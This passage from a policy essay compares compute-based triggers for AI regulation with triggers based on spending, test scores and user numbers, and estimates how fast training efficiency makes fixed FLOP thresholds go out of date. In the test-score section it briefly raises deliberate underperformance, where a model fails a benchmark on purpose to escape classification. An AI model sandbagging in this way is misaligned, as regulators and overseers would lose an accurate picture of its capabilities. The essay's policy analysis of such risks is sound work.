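A further problem is that "the most advanced" models change from year to year. Heim and Koessler think legislators intended this, since they would have named a date if they had wanted a fixed level. Suppose the leading models of 2028 use 10^27 operations and better methods than NewCo's. Neither OldCo's model nor NewCo's would then match them, and the Commission might have good reason to raise the threshold. The purpose argument would still favour counting efficiency, because the rules should cover both companies' models or neither, but it would not show that the threshold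 has to be lowered.

### Fewer amendments

A threshold that accounts for training efficiency should need fewer updates. If a statute sets it at the equivalent of 10^26 operations with 2024 training methods, a developer whose methods improve is covered at a lower raw count, and legislators don't have to vote on the change.

In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre projected that by the late 2020s or early 2030s developers could train frontier models with about 1,000 times the compute of GPT-4. Better algorithms could add another factor of 1,000, bringing effective compute to about a million times GPT-4's. If he is right, a raw threshold of 10^26 FLOP set in GPT-4's day would have to fall to about 10^23 to keep its original meaning. The Commission currently uses 10^23 as a sign that a model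 is general-purpose at all. A threshold set in effective compute could avoid the need for that revision.

*Beyond the Threshold*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that fixed thresholds against a moving target "will always become outdated", and cites the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold as an example. Mowshowitz made a more specific argument in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* (2024), when California's legislators replaced the bill's equivalent-performance clause with a condition that the compute cost more than $100 million. He complained that a bill which had "strengthened over time" would now get weaker. As computation gets cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, so the minimum size of a covered model rises. Better methods also make models below that size more capable.

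An efficiency-adjusted threshold gets stricter automatically, which can burden small developers. Heim and Koessler describe a dilemma in which better training methods give regulators a reason to lower the raw FLOP count, so that it still matches a given capability, and a reason to raise it, because startups and academics can now train models of that capability too. An efficiency-adjusted threshold only lowers the count. As the fixed level gets cheaper to reach, more small developers have to comply, until legislators amend the law.

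Alexander considered a similar worry about the raw figure, that in thirty years an academic group might be able to train a model with 10^26 operations. He preferred that risk to a threshold that rose automatically with the growth of compute, which would eventually pass the point at which models become dangerous and so exempt some dangerous models. He hoped legislators would raise the threshold themselves once larger models had proved safe, as they had raised California's minimum wage from its original $0.15 an hour.

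So legislators would still have to amend an effective-compute threshold, but mostly to relax it. If they are slow, harmless models stay regulated, whereas slow amendments to a fixed raw-FLOP threshold leave capable models unregulated. People who worry about catastrophes will usually prefer to regulate too many models, and people who worry about small companies will usually prefer to regulate too few.

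How long a performance threshold lasts also depends on the benchmarks used to measure it. In 2024 a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that SB 1047's thresholds would be obsolete "within a year", even with the equivalent-performance clause. That looks exaggerated, because the clause was tied to the performance of a 2024 training run, which doesn't change. But the commonly used benchmarks do change, and a regulator in 2030 would have to work out what a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024 would have scored on tests that did not exist at the time. The legislature would have fewer amendments to pass, but officials would have to do this work instead.

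## The case for using neither measure

Some critics reject both raw FLOP and effective compute because both are based on the operations used in training, which these critics think are the wrong thing to measure. In their view, adjusting the count for efficiency doesn't solve that problem. They would instead base legal duties on factors such as a model's training data, its developer's spending, its test results or its number of users.

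### The critiques of 2024

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) called compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relation between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly. Hooker headed Cohere For AI, the research lab of Cohere, which sells language models. The lab turned her essay into a policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds*.

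Much of Hooker's evidence comes from a public leaderboard of open models. In two years the best score among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39 to 77 percent, and many far larger models did worse than the best small ones. She credits better data, training methods and architectures.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it compares models by parameters, while the laws' thresholds are in operations. Training compute is roughly six operations per parameter per training token. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, while one with 176 billion parameters trained on 400 billion tokens takes only about 4.2 × 10^23. A small model that outperforms a larger one can therefore have used more compute.

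Effective compute would also meet part of the objection, since a small model that outperforms larger ones through better methods has a high multiplier. Hooker's other points apply to both measures. Researchers often fit scaling laws to fewer than 100 models, and the laws predict loss better than they predict particular skills, so a regulator can't tell how much compute, raw or effective, will produce a dangerous skill. Two models with the same compute can also differ greatly in risk if only one has had safety training. Those who defend a compute threshold as a crude filter can reply that the tests required above it are meant to find such differences.

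Hooker's alternative is a threshold that adjusts automatically, like the EU's poverty line, which is set at 60 percent of median income. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures, possibly including compute, and examine the top 5 to 10 percent. But they would need reports from the developers of ordinary models too, and a developer could not be sure where its model ranked until the others had reported.

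*Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) argues that operation counts fail to identify risky models because they ignore data. A model with trillions of parameters trained only on Shakespeare might never be able to reason about chemical weapons. A small model with the right data can also beat a large one at a narrow task. In a test of marking objects in pictures, a model with 170 million parameters scored 81.7, compared with 73.4 for one with 3 billion.

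Another of their examples does not support the point. They report that image classifiers became more accurate in under a year while the operations needed fell from 17.6 billion to 10.2 billion. Those must be operations per image, not the training total used in the laws, because an A100 chip does 17.6 billion operations in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

Gupta and colleagues propose no single trigger. They would extend existing rules on sensitive data, such as personal or classified information. Developers would document and filter their datasets and use the records as evidence. Unlike a raw FLOP count, this approach would cover small models with access to dangerous material and might exempt large ones whose developers had filtered it out. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a model can combine harmless facts into something dangerous, which a filter that checks items one by one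 would miss. They also say their argument would need revisiting if models learned to reason without memorising data.

Governor Newsom made a similar objection to size as a trigger when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that by focusing on the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

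That is a reason to cover more models, but because of the veto the bill covered none. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, replied that developers of a powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions" from American policymakers, Legal Dive reported. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which imposes lighter duties but uses the same operation count, so he evidently accepted the count for some purposes.

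### How the critiques have aged

The warning that compute and capability would diverge has held up fairly well. OpenAI released o1, the reasoning model that Epoch AI compared with GPT-4o, two months after Hooker's essay. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), regulators could track chips and energy and roughly predict the next model's ability from scaling laws while developers relied mainly on bigger pre-training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) also treats Hooker's verdict as a current concern.

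Other parts of the case are out of date. Hooker wrote that no deployed model met the American threshold, and Gupta and colleagues doubted the usefulness of a threshold that excluded GPT-4, which they estimated took 2.2 × 10^25 operations to train. But the median projection in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is that 81 models will exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and 165 will exceed 10^25, which raises the problem of too many models for regulators to supervise. The claim that size no longer helps much is also weaker now, because the models with more training compute kept their lead in Ruiloba Portilla's comparison.

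### Four developers under other triggers

Proposals published in 2025 use a developer's spending, a model's test scores and its number of users instead. The table applies these measures to four invented developers, with illustrative thresholds of $1 billion a year in spending, the score of a chosen reference model and 1 million users.

| Developer | Raw count above 10^26 | Spending | Test scores | Users |
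| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Giant company: $3 billion a year, strong model from 8 × 10^24 operations, widely used | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Young company: $300 million a year, strong model from 1.2 × 10^26 operations, used only in-house | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Startup: $20 million a year, strong distilled model from 10^24 operations, few customers | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
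| Chatbot company: $40 million a year, weak model from 5 × 10^23 operations, 5 million users | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

### Spending

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of models. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only illustrative. Ball had earlier criticised SB 1047 for covering startups, and he joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper.

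One argument for using neither measure is that the operation count is getting harder to define. A legislature would have to decide whether to count failed runs, or the computation used to produce synthetic data. If a model keeps learning after release, all the computation used to run it might count as training. If a covered model discovers a better architecture, it is unclear whether the law would cover a smaller model built on it. Each question has several defensible answers, and states may choose different ones. Effective compute has the same problems when developers calculate it by multiplying a raw count by a separate efficiency estimate.

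Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some risks don't come from any particular model. A company can let a foreign government steal a valuable training secret, or fail to notice a saboteur on its staff. It may also have a capable model that lacks information about pathogens and a weaker one that has it, and the two could be dangerous together. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, whose products can become risky overnight because of what the firm does elsewhere. Drug regulators, by contrast, can work product by product because a medicine rarely changes after it ships.

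The developer would prove its status with its accounts and its budget for the year, so it would know its duties before starting a training run. Planned spending therefore avoids the usual complaint that company measures come too late. Revenue is still open to that complaint, because the young company in the table might have none when its model could already be stolen from its servers.

Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier developers, so this trigger would cover few firms. It would drop the young company, which spends only $300 million a year, and add the giant company, which could not avoid the rules by training more efficiently.

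A company might try to split its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to treat such subsidiaries as one company, such as the common-control tests in banking, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. They say less about reclassification inside a company. A firm with a search engine and a chatbot could book model development as ordinary product engineering. It would also have to decide how much of the price of its chips to count in each year. Auditors could handle these questions, but the definition of spending might end up almost as detailed as the operation count it replaced.

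The startup in the table is a harder problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their trigger may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and they say they have no "very good answer" for regulating those models. They suggest investing in the defences of critical infrastructure. They are also wary of regulating uses instead, as Newsom seemed to favour in his message. HB 1709, a Texas bill that took this approach, was so broad that a small business advertising a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment.

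American officials may already be moving towards rules for firms. According to an article in Lawfare, the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, an industry body whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. This approach would still require a legal definition of "frontier developer".

### Test scores

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, released six studies by outside experts in October 2025, two of which concern alternatives to the operation count. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) works out how to use benchmark scores.

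The method starts with a varied set of tests in subjects such as science, mathematics and programming. Principal component analysis, a statistical technique, then finds the few weighted combinations of scores that explain most of the differences between models. In earlier research, three combinations explained 97 percent of the variation. The weights are used to turn a model's scores into a single figure, and the model has high-impact capabilities if its figure is at least as high as a reference model's. Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the example but left the choice to the regulator. They would update the tests and the reference model every six months.

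If the legal trigger were a model's performance on a basket of general tests, the developer's evidence would be its test results, which most developers already produce. Compared with a compute threshold, this trigger would add a startup's distilled model and drop a large model that performed poorly. It resembles an equivalent-performance clause but doesn't require anyone to work out how many operations the reference method would have needed. It would probably miss a narrow biology model, because general tests don't measure the relevant skills.

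Hobbhahn and colleagues propose clearing any model that does poorly on a single benchmark, which would spare developers some testing and save money. But a developer could then get a model cleared by failing one test on purpose, so the scheme relies heavily on their proposed safeguards against deliberate underperformance. They also leave open whether their method is suitable for classifying a model as a systemic risk.

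A law could instead test directly for dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons. A companion study in the collection, from the Joint Research Centre (2025), urges policymakers to encourage robust, standardised safety benchmarks, which suggests that these benchmarks are not ready. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if finding a dangerous ability triggers regulation, developers have a reason not to look for one. Developers also cannot plan around a trigger without published criteria. The advocacy group ARI complains of this in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, claiming that the Trump administration regularly blocks model releases on unspecified criteria.

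The main weakness of both kinds of test is that the final scores come after training, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think a model's abilities are hardest to judge during training. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends the operation count because it spares startups the cost of testing models that are very unlikely to be dangerous. Heim and Koessler call the contest between the two triggers "misguided" because they want capability thresholds to supplement compute thresholds.

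### Users

The other study, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), concerns a model's reach, defined as the number of people who interact with it directly. It focuses more on bias than on weapons. A chatbot that slants its answers on politics has little effect on one user, but it might shift public opinion if millions rely on it, even if it is not a frontier model.

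Companies that host models would report how many users sent each model more than a set number of requests in a month. Röttger and colleagues expect that only hosts with thousands of users would have to report, and that a model's reach would start to count towards systemic risk once it had millions of users. The authority would add up the reports, because several companies may host the same model. Most hosts already keep the logs needed for this, but some people would be counted twice, and a business account may count as one user while serving thousands.

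A trigger based on reach, or the number of users, would cover the chatbot company that a raw FLOP count misses, but it would no longer cover the young company, whose powerful model has no outside users. A developer can forecast how many users a model will have, but the actual number is known only after release, which is too late to trigger any duty to test or secure the model beforehand. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and propose it as one criterion among several.

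The EU AI Act already uses reach in this limited way. When the Commission considers designating a model trained with fewer operations than the Act's threshold, it presumes a high impact on the internal market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to the model. It must also consider the number of registered end users, but the Act sets no figure for this.

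## How fast a fixed operation count goes out of date

Spending, test scores, user numbers and effective compute are all harder to apply than an operation count. Whether a legislature should accept the extra trouble depends a good deal on how fast the count goes out of date. *The Closing Window* cites estimates of yearly efficiency gains that range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60, partly because the researchers measured different things. The lower figure covers pre-training between 2012 and 2023, while the higher one covers how quickly developers in 2023 to 2025 caught up with levels that other models had already reached.

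### Estimates of about 3 times a year

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, compared 231 models from 2012 to 2023 by their loss on standard collections of text. They started with a scaling law that predicts loss from a model's parameters and training tokens, let each parameter and token count for slightly more every year, and estimated the yearly increase that best fitted the data. Their preferred version implies that the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, taken from a 2024 study.

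The method falsely assumes that all developers had equally good recipes at any given date. One of the researchers behind the 2024 estimate concedes this in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He mentions Parker Whitfill's argument that the assumption could distort the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Using updated data, he also gives a much wider interval for the 2024 estimate, 1.5 to 64 times a year.

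Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, deal with this problem by giving each large developer its own level of efficiency. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and measured performance by MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of 7.5 between the first group of models and the last. The midpoints of those groups are 19 or 20 months apart, so the gain was about 3.5-fold a year. On a set of hard mathematics problems the gain was 11-fold, or a little over 4-fold a year. So the old figure holds up fairly well on newer models and a different measure of performance, at least for progress that all developers share.

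The newest estimate, from Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is lower. It pools four earlier results into a rate of 0.92 log points a year, a factor of about 2.5, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. But half of the weight is on the fall in the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score, which no AI law counts. The other half combines the 2024 estimate with one for image classifiers and one that leaves out all gains that depend on the size of the training run. This mixture made sense for Tadepalli's question, which was how efficiently AI systems could do research, but it is only weak evidence about training thresholds.

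### An estimate of 6 times a year

Loss is a poor measure of what regulators care about, and individual benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. GPT-4 is at 1.60 on this scale, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

They then assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

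capability = k × ln(C) + b

Here k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the recipe. Estimating k required models that shared a recipe but differed in size, and there was enough data for three families, all versions of Meta's Llama. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get a year's improvement from compute alone, a developer would have needed about 6 times as many operations (e^(0.297/0.168)).

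The result depends heavily on k, because if extra compute helps only a little, better recipes must account for more of the progress. The Llama 2 models have a k of 0.20, which gives 4× a year, and the Llama 3.1 models have a k of 0.12, which gives 20× a year. Across the three families, the confidence intervals run from 1× to 50× a year, and all these estimates rest on twelve models. Using the models with the best recipes at each date, instead of the most capable ones, gives about 9× a year.

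The researcher at Epoch AI has since made a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50, that tries to include progress in post-training. He adds that he might give a different number on another day. He worked on several of the estimates, but his figure is a considered judgement that the statistics don't determine.

### Catching up is faster than leading

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, used a simpler measure, which was how the size of the smallest training run that reached a given level of capability had changed over time. The operation counts came from Epoch AI and the capability scores from Artificial Analysis, whose index averaged ten benchmarks. For each level, Scher listed the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model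 had, and fitted a line through their operation counts.

The compute needed to reach the median level fell by a factor of 16 a year. A weighted average, using weights Scher chose by judgement, gave 57, which the title rounds to 60. The factors for individual levels ranged from 2 to 30,000 a year. The extreme figure arose partly because xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach that level, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute, which does not mean that training methods improved tenfold in that week.

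A commenter objected that Grok 3 and one large Llama model were driving the results, but withdrew the claim after Scher removed both and got a median of 16 again and a weighted average of 44. Other objections are harder to answer. Developers of newer models are more likely to train for the benchmarks, benchmark questions leak into training data over time, and the counts mostly leave out post-training. Scher's overall estimate is a factor of 20 a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200, and the commenter agreed that 3 was too low for catching up.

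Mertens and colleagues also found that, among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in at most a little over two years, a factor of at least 6 per year. With small developers included, the drop was close to 8,000-fold, or a factor of about 60 per year over the same period. However, a model had already reached this score in January 2023, and the rate could be different at capability levels that worry a safety regulator.

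Catching up is easier than reaching a capability level first, for several reasons. A follower can train its model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation), and it knows that the level is achievable and perhaps roughly how. The developer of the first model to reach the level may also have used a great deal of compute to make up for a mediocre recipe. Distillation can reduce the compute needed to match the best existing model, but the leader has no stronger model to learn from, so distillation doesn't give it a better model for the same number of operations.

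Progress at the frontier is therefore a different quantity, the amount by which better methods would improve the leading models if compute stayed the same. Nobody can observe it directly, because developers increase compute and improve their methods at the same time. If legislators want to cover every model above a constant level of capability, their threshold goes out of date at the catch-up rate, since anyone may use the method that needs the least compute. If they want to cover the leading models of the day, how fast it goes out of date depends on the rate of frontier progress and the growth of the largest training runs.

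### What 10^26 operations in 2024 equals in 2026

Suppose a developer trained a model with 10^26 operations in 2024. For each estimated rate, the table shows how many operations would give the same capability two years later, and when 10^25 would be enough.

| Gain per year | Source of the rate | Operations needed in 2026 | Time until 10^25 is enough | Legal lines the 2026 model falls below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
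| 2.5 times | Tadepalli, mainly the cost of running models | 1.6 × 10^25 | 30 months | 10^26 (California, New York, Illinois, South Korea's draft) |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, 2024, pre-training | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months | 10^26 |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, 2025, most capable models | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months | 10^26 and the EU's 10^25 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI, best guess | 1.0 × 10^24 | 12 months | 10^26 and 10^25 |
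| 16 times | Scher, median for catching up | 3.9 × 10^23 | 10 months | 10^26 and 10^25 |
| 60 times | Scher, weighted average for catching up | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months | 10^26, 10^25 and the EU's 10^23 sign of a general-purpose model |

In every row, a 2026 model that matches one covered in 2024 falls below the American threshold of 10^26 operations. It stays above the EU's threshold for systemic risk only at the two lowest rates, and only narrowly at 3 times a year. The disagreement among researchers about the rate therefore matters less for California's rule than for the EU's.

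The bottom row is hard to believe. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the chips for a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million. The chips for an equivalent run in 2026 would cost about $2 million at 6 times a year, but only $20,000 at 60. Scher observed that rate over short periods, at capability levels that many developers had reason to pursue, and it may not hold for two years at the frontier. Epoch AI checks its own guess of 10 times a year in a similar way. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer model's recipe should be a million times more efficient, which seems too much for the differences in their architecture and training algorithms to explain.

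One explanation is that much of the gain came from better data. Developers used to train on text straight from the web and now filter it heavily, or have other models write it. Another is that some improvements help large runs more than small ones. Epoch AI describes experiments that compare the LSTM, an older architecture, with the transformer that language models now use. The transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, most of it from the switch to the transformer and a better balance between parameters and data.

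If that is right, part of what looks like steady yearly progress came from applying the same two ideas to larger runs. Developers were already using both in 2024, so a threshold with a 2024 baseline would age more slowly than the historical average suggests. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the lines extrapolate another five orders of magnitude. The experiments also don't explain why models kept improving during a year in which, according to Epoch AI, training compute grew little. Better data probably explains that, and there is no obvious reason for such gains to have ended in 2024.

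### Why the count and capability drift apart

Gains from post-training are harder for a regulator to account for than gains from pre-training, because post-training gains are uneven and researchers have little data on them. Epoch AI found only one estimate of the yearly gain from post-training, an informal figure of 3 times from Anthropic, which gave no reasoning.

The earlier comparison of GPT-4o and o1-high showed that a little reasoning training can improve a model a great deal. DeepSeek's R1-Zero allows a cleaner comparison because the company trained a known base model by reinforcement learning alone. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind report that R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition rose from 10 percent to 71 percent over 8,000 steps of this training. The extra training took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training, so it would have raised the total under the California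 or EU count by about 20 percent.

The broad legal count will capture more of this as reasoning runs get larger. In 2025 the same writers estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, against four or five times a year for pre-training. At that rate, reasoning training would go from using a fifth as many operations as pre-training to twice as many within five months. The growth can't continue for long once reasoning training takes up most of the budget. But a model that stayed under a threshold in 2025 because its reasoning training used little compute might have a successor well over it.

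Distillation hides compute from the count more thoroughly. The developer of a small model reports the operations used to train it, and most policies ignore the larger run that produced its teacher. Synthetic data can hide compute in a similar way. Microsoft trained phi-4 partly on text that GPT-4o wrote, and generating the text took about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's pre-training. The preamble to the EU's AI Act mentions generating such data, but not training the model that generates it. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft got about 60 times more out of its compute than small developers did, which was among the largest advantages in their data. Some of that advantage may come from OpenAI's compute.

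Developers can also shift computation from training to answering. Tadepalli cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute can make a model about ten times cheaper to run at the same capability. The trade should also work in reverse, so a developer who accepts higher running costs can train a model with fewer operations. Tools add capability without any training. Anthropic's Claude Code, for instance, makes the same model a much better programmer by giving it access to files and other software.

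Researchers disagree about how much a regulator should worry about capability that comes from longer answers. Scher scores each model at its most thorough setting, arguing that the cost of running a model is usually trivial for someone who wants to do harm. One group paid about $24 for each working software attack it produced with language models. The commenter replied that running costs are large enough to matter on tasks at the edge of what models can do. Scher's position seems more relevant to a legal threshold, because a criminal or a hostile state needs only a few successes and could afford a model that is too expensive for ordinary customers.

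### Strong models with low counts

The best documented case is DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released in September 2025. Scher cites Epoch AI's estimate that its training took 3.8 × 10^24 operations, which is under 40 percent of the EU threshold and under 4 percent of the American one. It scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 21.5 on the same index, and its training took about 2.2 × 10^25 operations, according to the estimate Gupta and colleagues used. The EU's presumption would therefore cover GPT-4 but miss a much stronger model trained with about a sixth of the compute.

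The comparison somewhat favors DeepSeek. The index includes tasks that require software tools, which few developers trained for in early 2023, and the count for V3.2-Exp probably leaves out most post-training. Even so, the model would cross 10^25 FLOP only if the missing stages used more than one and a half times the compute already counted. The comparable ratio for R1-Zero was only a fifth.

Smaller models show the same pattern. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and beat it on the benchmarks with a tenth of the training compute, about 7.8 × 10^23 operations. The EU's presumption applies to neither model, since both are below 10^25, the older one by only about a fifth. But they show how much one company can improve its training methods in less than a year. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute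 as GPT-3 and does substantially better on a general knowledge test. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's models that training efficiency improves by a factor of 2 to 5 a year, which is closer to the pre-training estimates than to Scher's.

GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well, and Epoch AI estimates that it took roughly a fifth of the compute. GPT-5 would be at or under the American threshold if Grok 4's training run used 5 × 10^26 operations or fewer. On the combined scale of 38 benchmarks, GPT-5 is ahead of GPT-4.5, OpenAI's large model from earlier that year, by about as much as the frontier usually advances in a year. OpenAI hasn't published either model's operation count, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from extra compute.

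### Whether the leaders stay above the line

Defenders of a fixed count can reasonably reply that when developers find a more efficient training method, they usually use it to train a bigger model rather than to save compute. The most capable models therefore stay above the threshold, even as staying under it becomes easier.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports that the largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year over the last decade, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a rate of fivefold. The largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP already. If a leading developer's largest run used exactly 10^26 FLOP in 2024 and its runs grew fourfold each year, it would reach 1.6 × 10^27 in 2026, sixteen times the American threshold. The law would cover the developer even though a raw count leaves out improvements in its training methods.

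Mertens and colleagues found that compute accounted for 77 percent of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, and 88 percent for GPT-4.5, the best in their last. Frontier training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold in between, which they calculate could explain the whole improvement in the top score. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, University of Chicago researchers report that developers have historically needed a lot of compute to develop and validate the largest algorithmic advances. A small laboratory is therefore unlikely to overtake the leaders through better algorithms alone.

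However, the data of Mertens and colleagues end in March 2025, before GPT-5 came out. GPT-5 suggests that a leading model need not come from the largest training run, at least while reasoning training can still bring gains for little compute. This may have been temporary, if developers have since scaled up reasoning training as fast as they did in 2025. Public operation counts for 2026 models would show whether it was, but developers have published very little.

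The reply also does not address followers. While the leader in the example moves up to 1.6 × 10^27 operations, a follower could match the leader's 2024 model with 2.8 × 10^24 if efficiency improves sixfold a year, the middle estimate, so the law would cover only the leader. How much that matters depends on whether the 2024 level was dangerous and on whether the law should track a fixed level or the frontier. Reinvestment is convincing evidence that a fixed count will keep finding the top few developers, but it doesn't show that the models below the line are weak.

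### Data that would narrow the range

The easiest improvement would be for developers to disclose more operation counts. Erben and colleagues noted in 2025 that, of the companies with reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods and how it divided its compute, so the researchers had to rely partly on informal conversations with employees. Separate counts for pre-training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation would let researchers estimate progress in post-training, which nobody can do properly now. These figures would be most useful for small, efficient models, because a regulator that receives reports only on runs above its threshold won't learn how far below it a strong model can be trained.

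The estimate of 6 times a year relies on the three Llama families because few other developers have published several sizes of model trained with one recipe. Half a dozen more families, from different companies and at larger scales, would make the estimate of k more precise. Ho and colleagues also say they lack the data to test whether efficiency improves faster at 10^25 operations than at 10^21. If it does, a single yearly rate is wrong for at least one of the EU's two thresholds, which differ by a factor of 100.

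Researchers could answer part of this by training old and new recipes side by side at several sizes, as in the comparison of the LSTM and the transformer, but with runs well above 10^18 operations. This is expensive for a university but would cost a large developer very little, since it already runs small versions of a recipe before committing to a large one.

Scher also predicted that by 29 September 2026 the smallest training run to score 65 on the index would use about 1.9 × 10^23 operations, with an 80 percent interval from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. The commenter who had criticised the method predicted 3 × 10^23. Either forecast would mean that the compute needed for that score had fallen by more than a factor of ten in a year. Both can now be checked, given the 2025 version of the index and a reliable operation count for the smallest model that passes.

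## Whether the threshold should follow a fixed level of capability or the frontier

Strong models trained with few operations matter more to some legislatures than to others. A legislature that wants its rules to cover every model that can do certain dangerous things, however old or cheap, needs a fixed-level threshold, which is meant to catch every model that reaches a constant level of capability. A legislature that wants to watch the leading models, because new dangers will probably appear there first, needs a frontier-relative threshold, which moves with the largest or most capable models. Both might agree that the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold is out of date, but the first would want to lower it and the second would want to raise it.

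### The EU threshold over two years

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024, and the Commission can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models from August 2026. Suppose 10^25 FLOP was exactly the right threshold in August 2024.

If the aim is a fixed level of capability, the number has to fall to 1.1 × 10^24 by August 2026 if methods improve 3 times a year, and to 2.8 × 10^23 if they improve 6 times. (At 16 times a year, Scher's median rate for catching up, it would be 3.9 × 10^22, which is below the EU's sign that a model is general-purpose at all.)

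A threshold meant to follow the frontier has to rise as the largest training runs grow. If those runs grow four- to fivefold a year, the threshold would be 16 to 25 times higher after two years.

| Aim and assumed yearly rates | Raw operations, August 2026 | Effective operations, August 2026 (2024 baseline recipe) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed level, methods improve 3 times | 1.1 × 10^24 | 10^25 |
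| Fixed level, methods improve 6 times | 2.8 × 10^23 | 10^25 |
| Frontier, largest runs grow 4 times and methods improve 3 times | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^27 |
| Frontier, largest runs grow 5 times and methods improve 6 times | 2.5 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^27 |

Even with the mildest rates in the table, the two aims lead to raw thresholds that differ by a factor of about 140. A model trained in August 2026 with 5 × 10^24 operations and a recipe nine times as efficient as the 2024 one would have an effective compute of 4.5 × 10^25 operations. A fixed-level threshold would easily cover it, but it would have only about a thirtieth of the operations needed to meet a frontier-relative threshold.

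The last column shows why effective compute suits only a threshold meant to stay at a fixed level of capability. For that aim, a legislature can leave the effective threshold at 10^25. But the effective compute of the leading models grows faster than their raw compute, because the gains from larger runs and better methods multiply. A legislature that wanted to follow the frontier would have to raise an effective threshold 144-fold in two years, compared with 16-fold for a raw one.

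Effective compute could still help to rank models from the same year, since one developer may reach the frontier with a smaller training run than another. But setting a raw compute threshold well below the largest run deals with much of that problem. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took roughly a fifth of Grok 4's compute, so a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would have covered both.

### Heim and Koessler's dilemma

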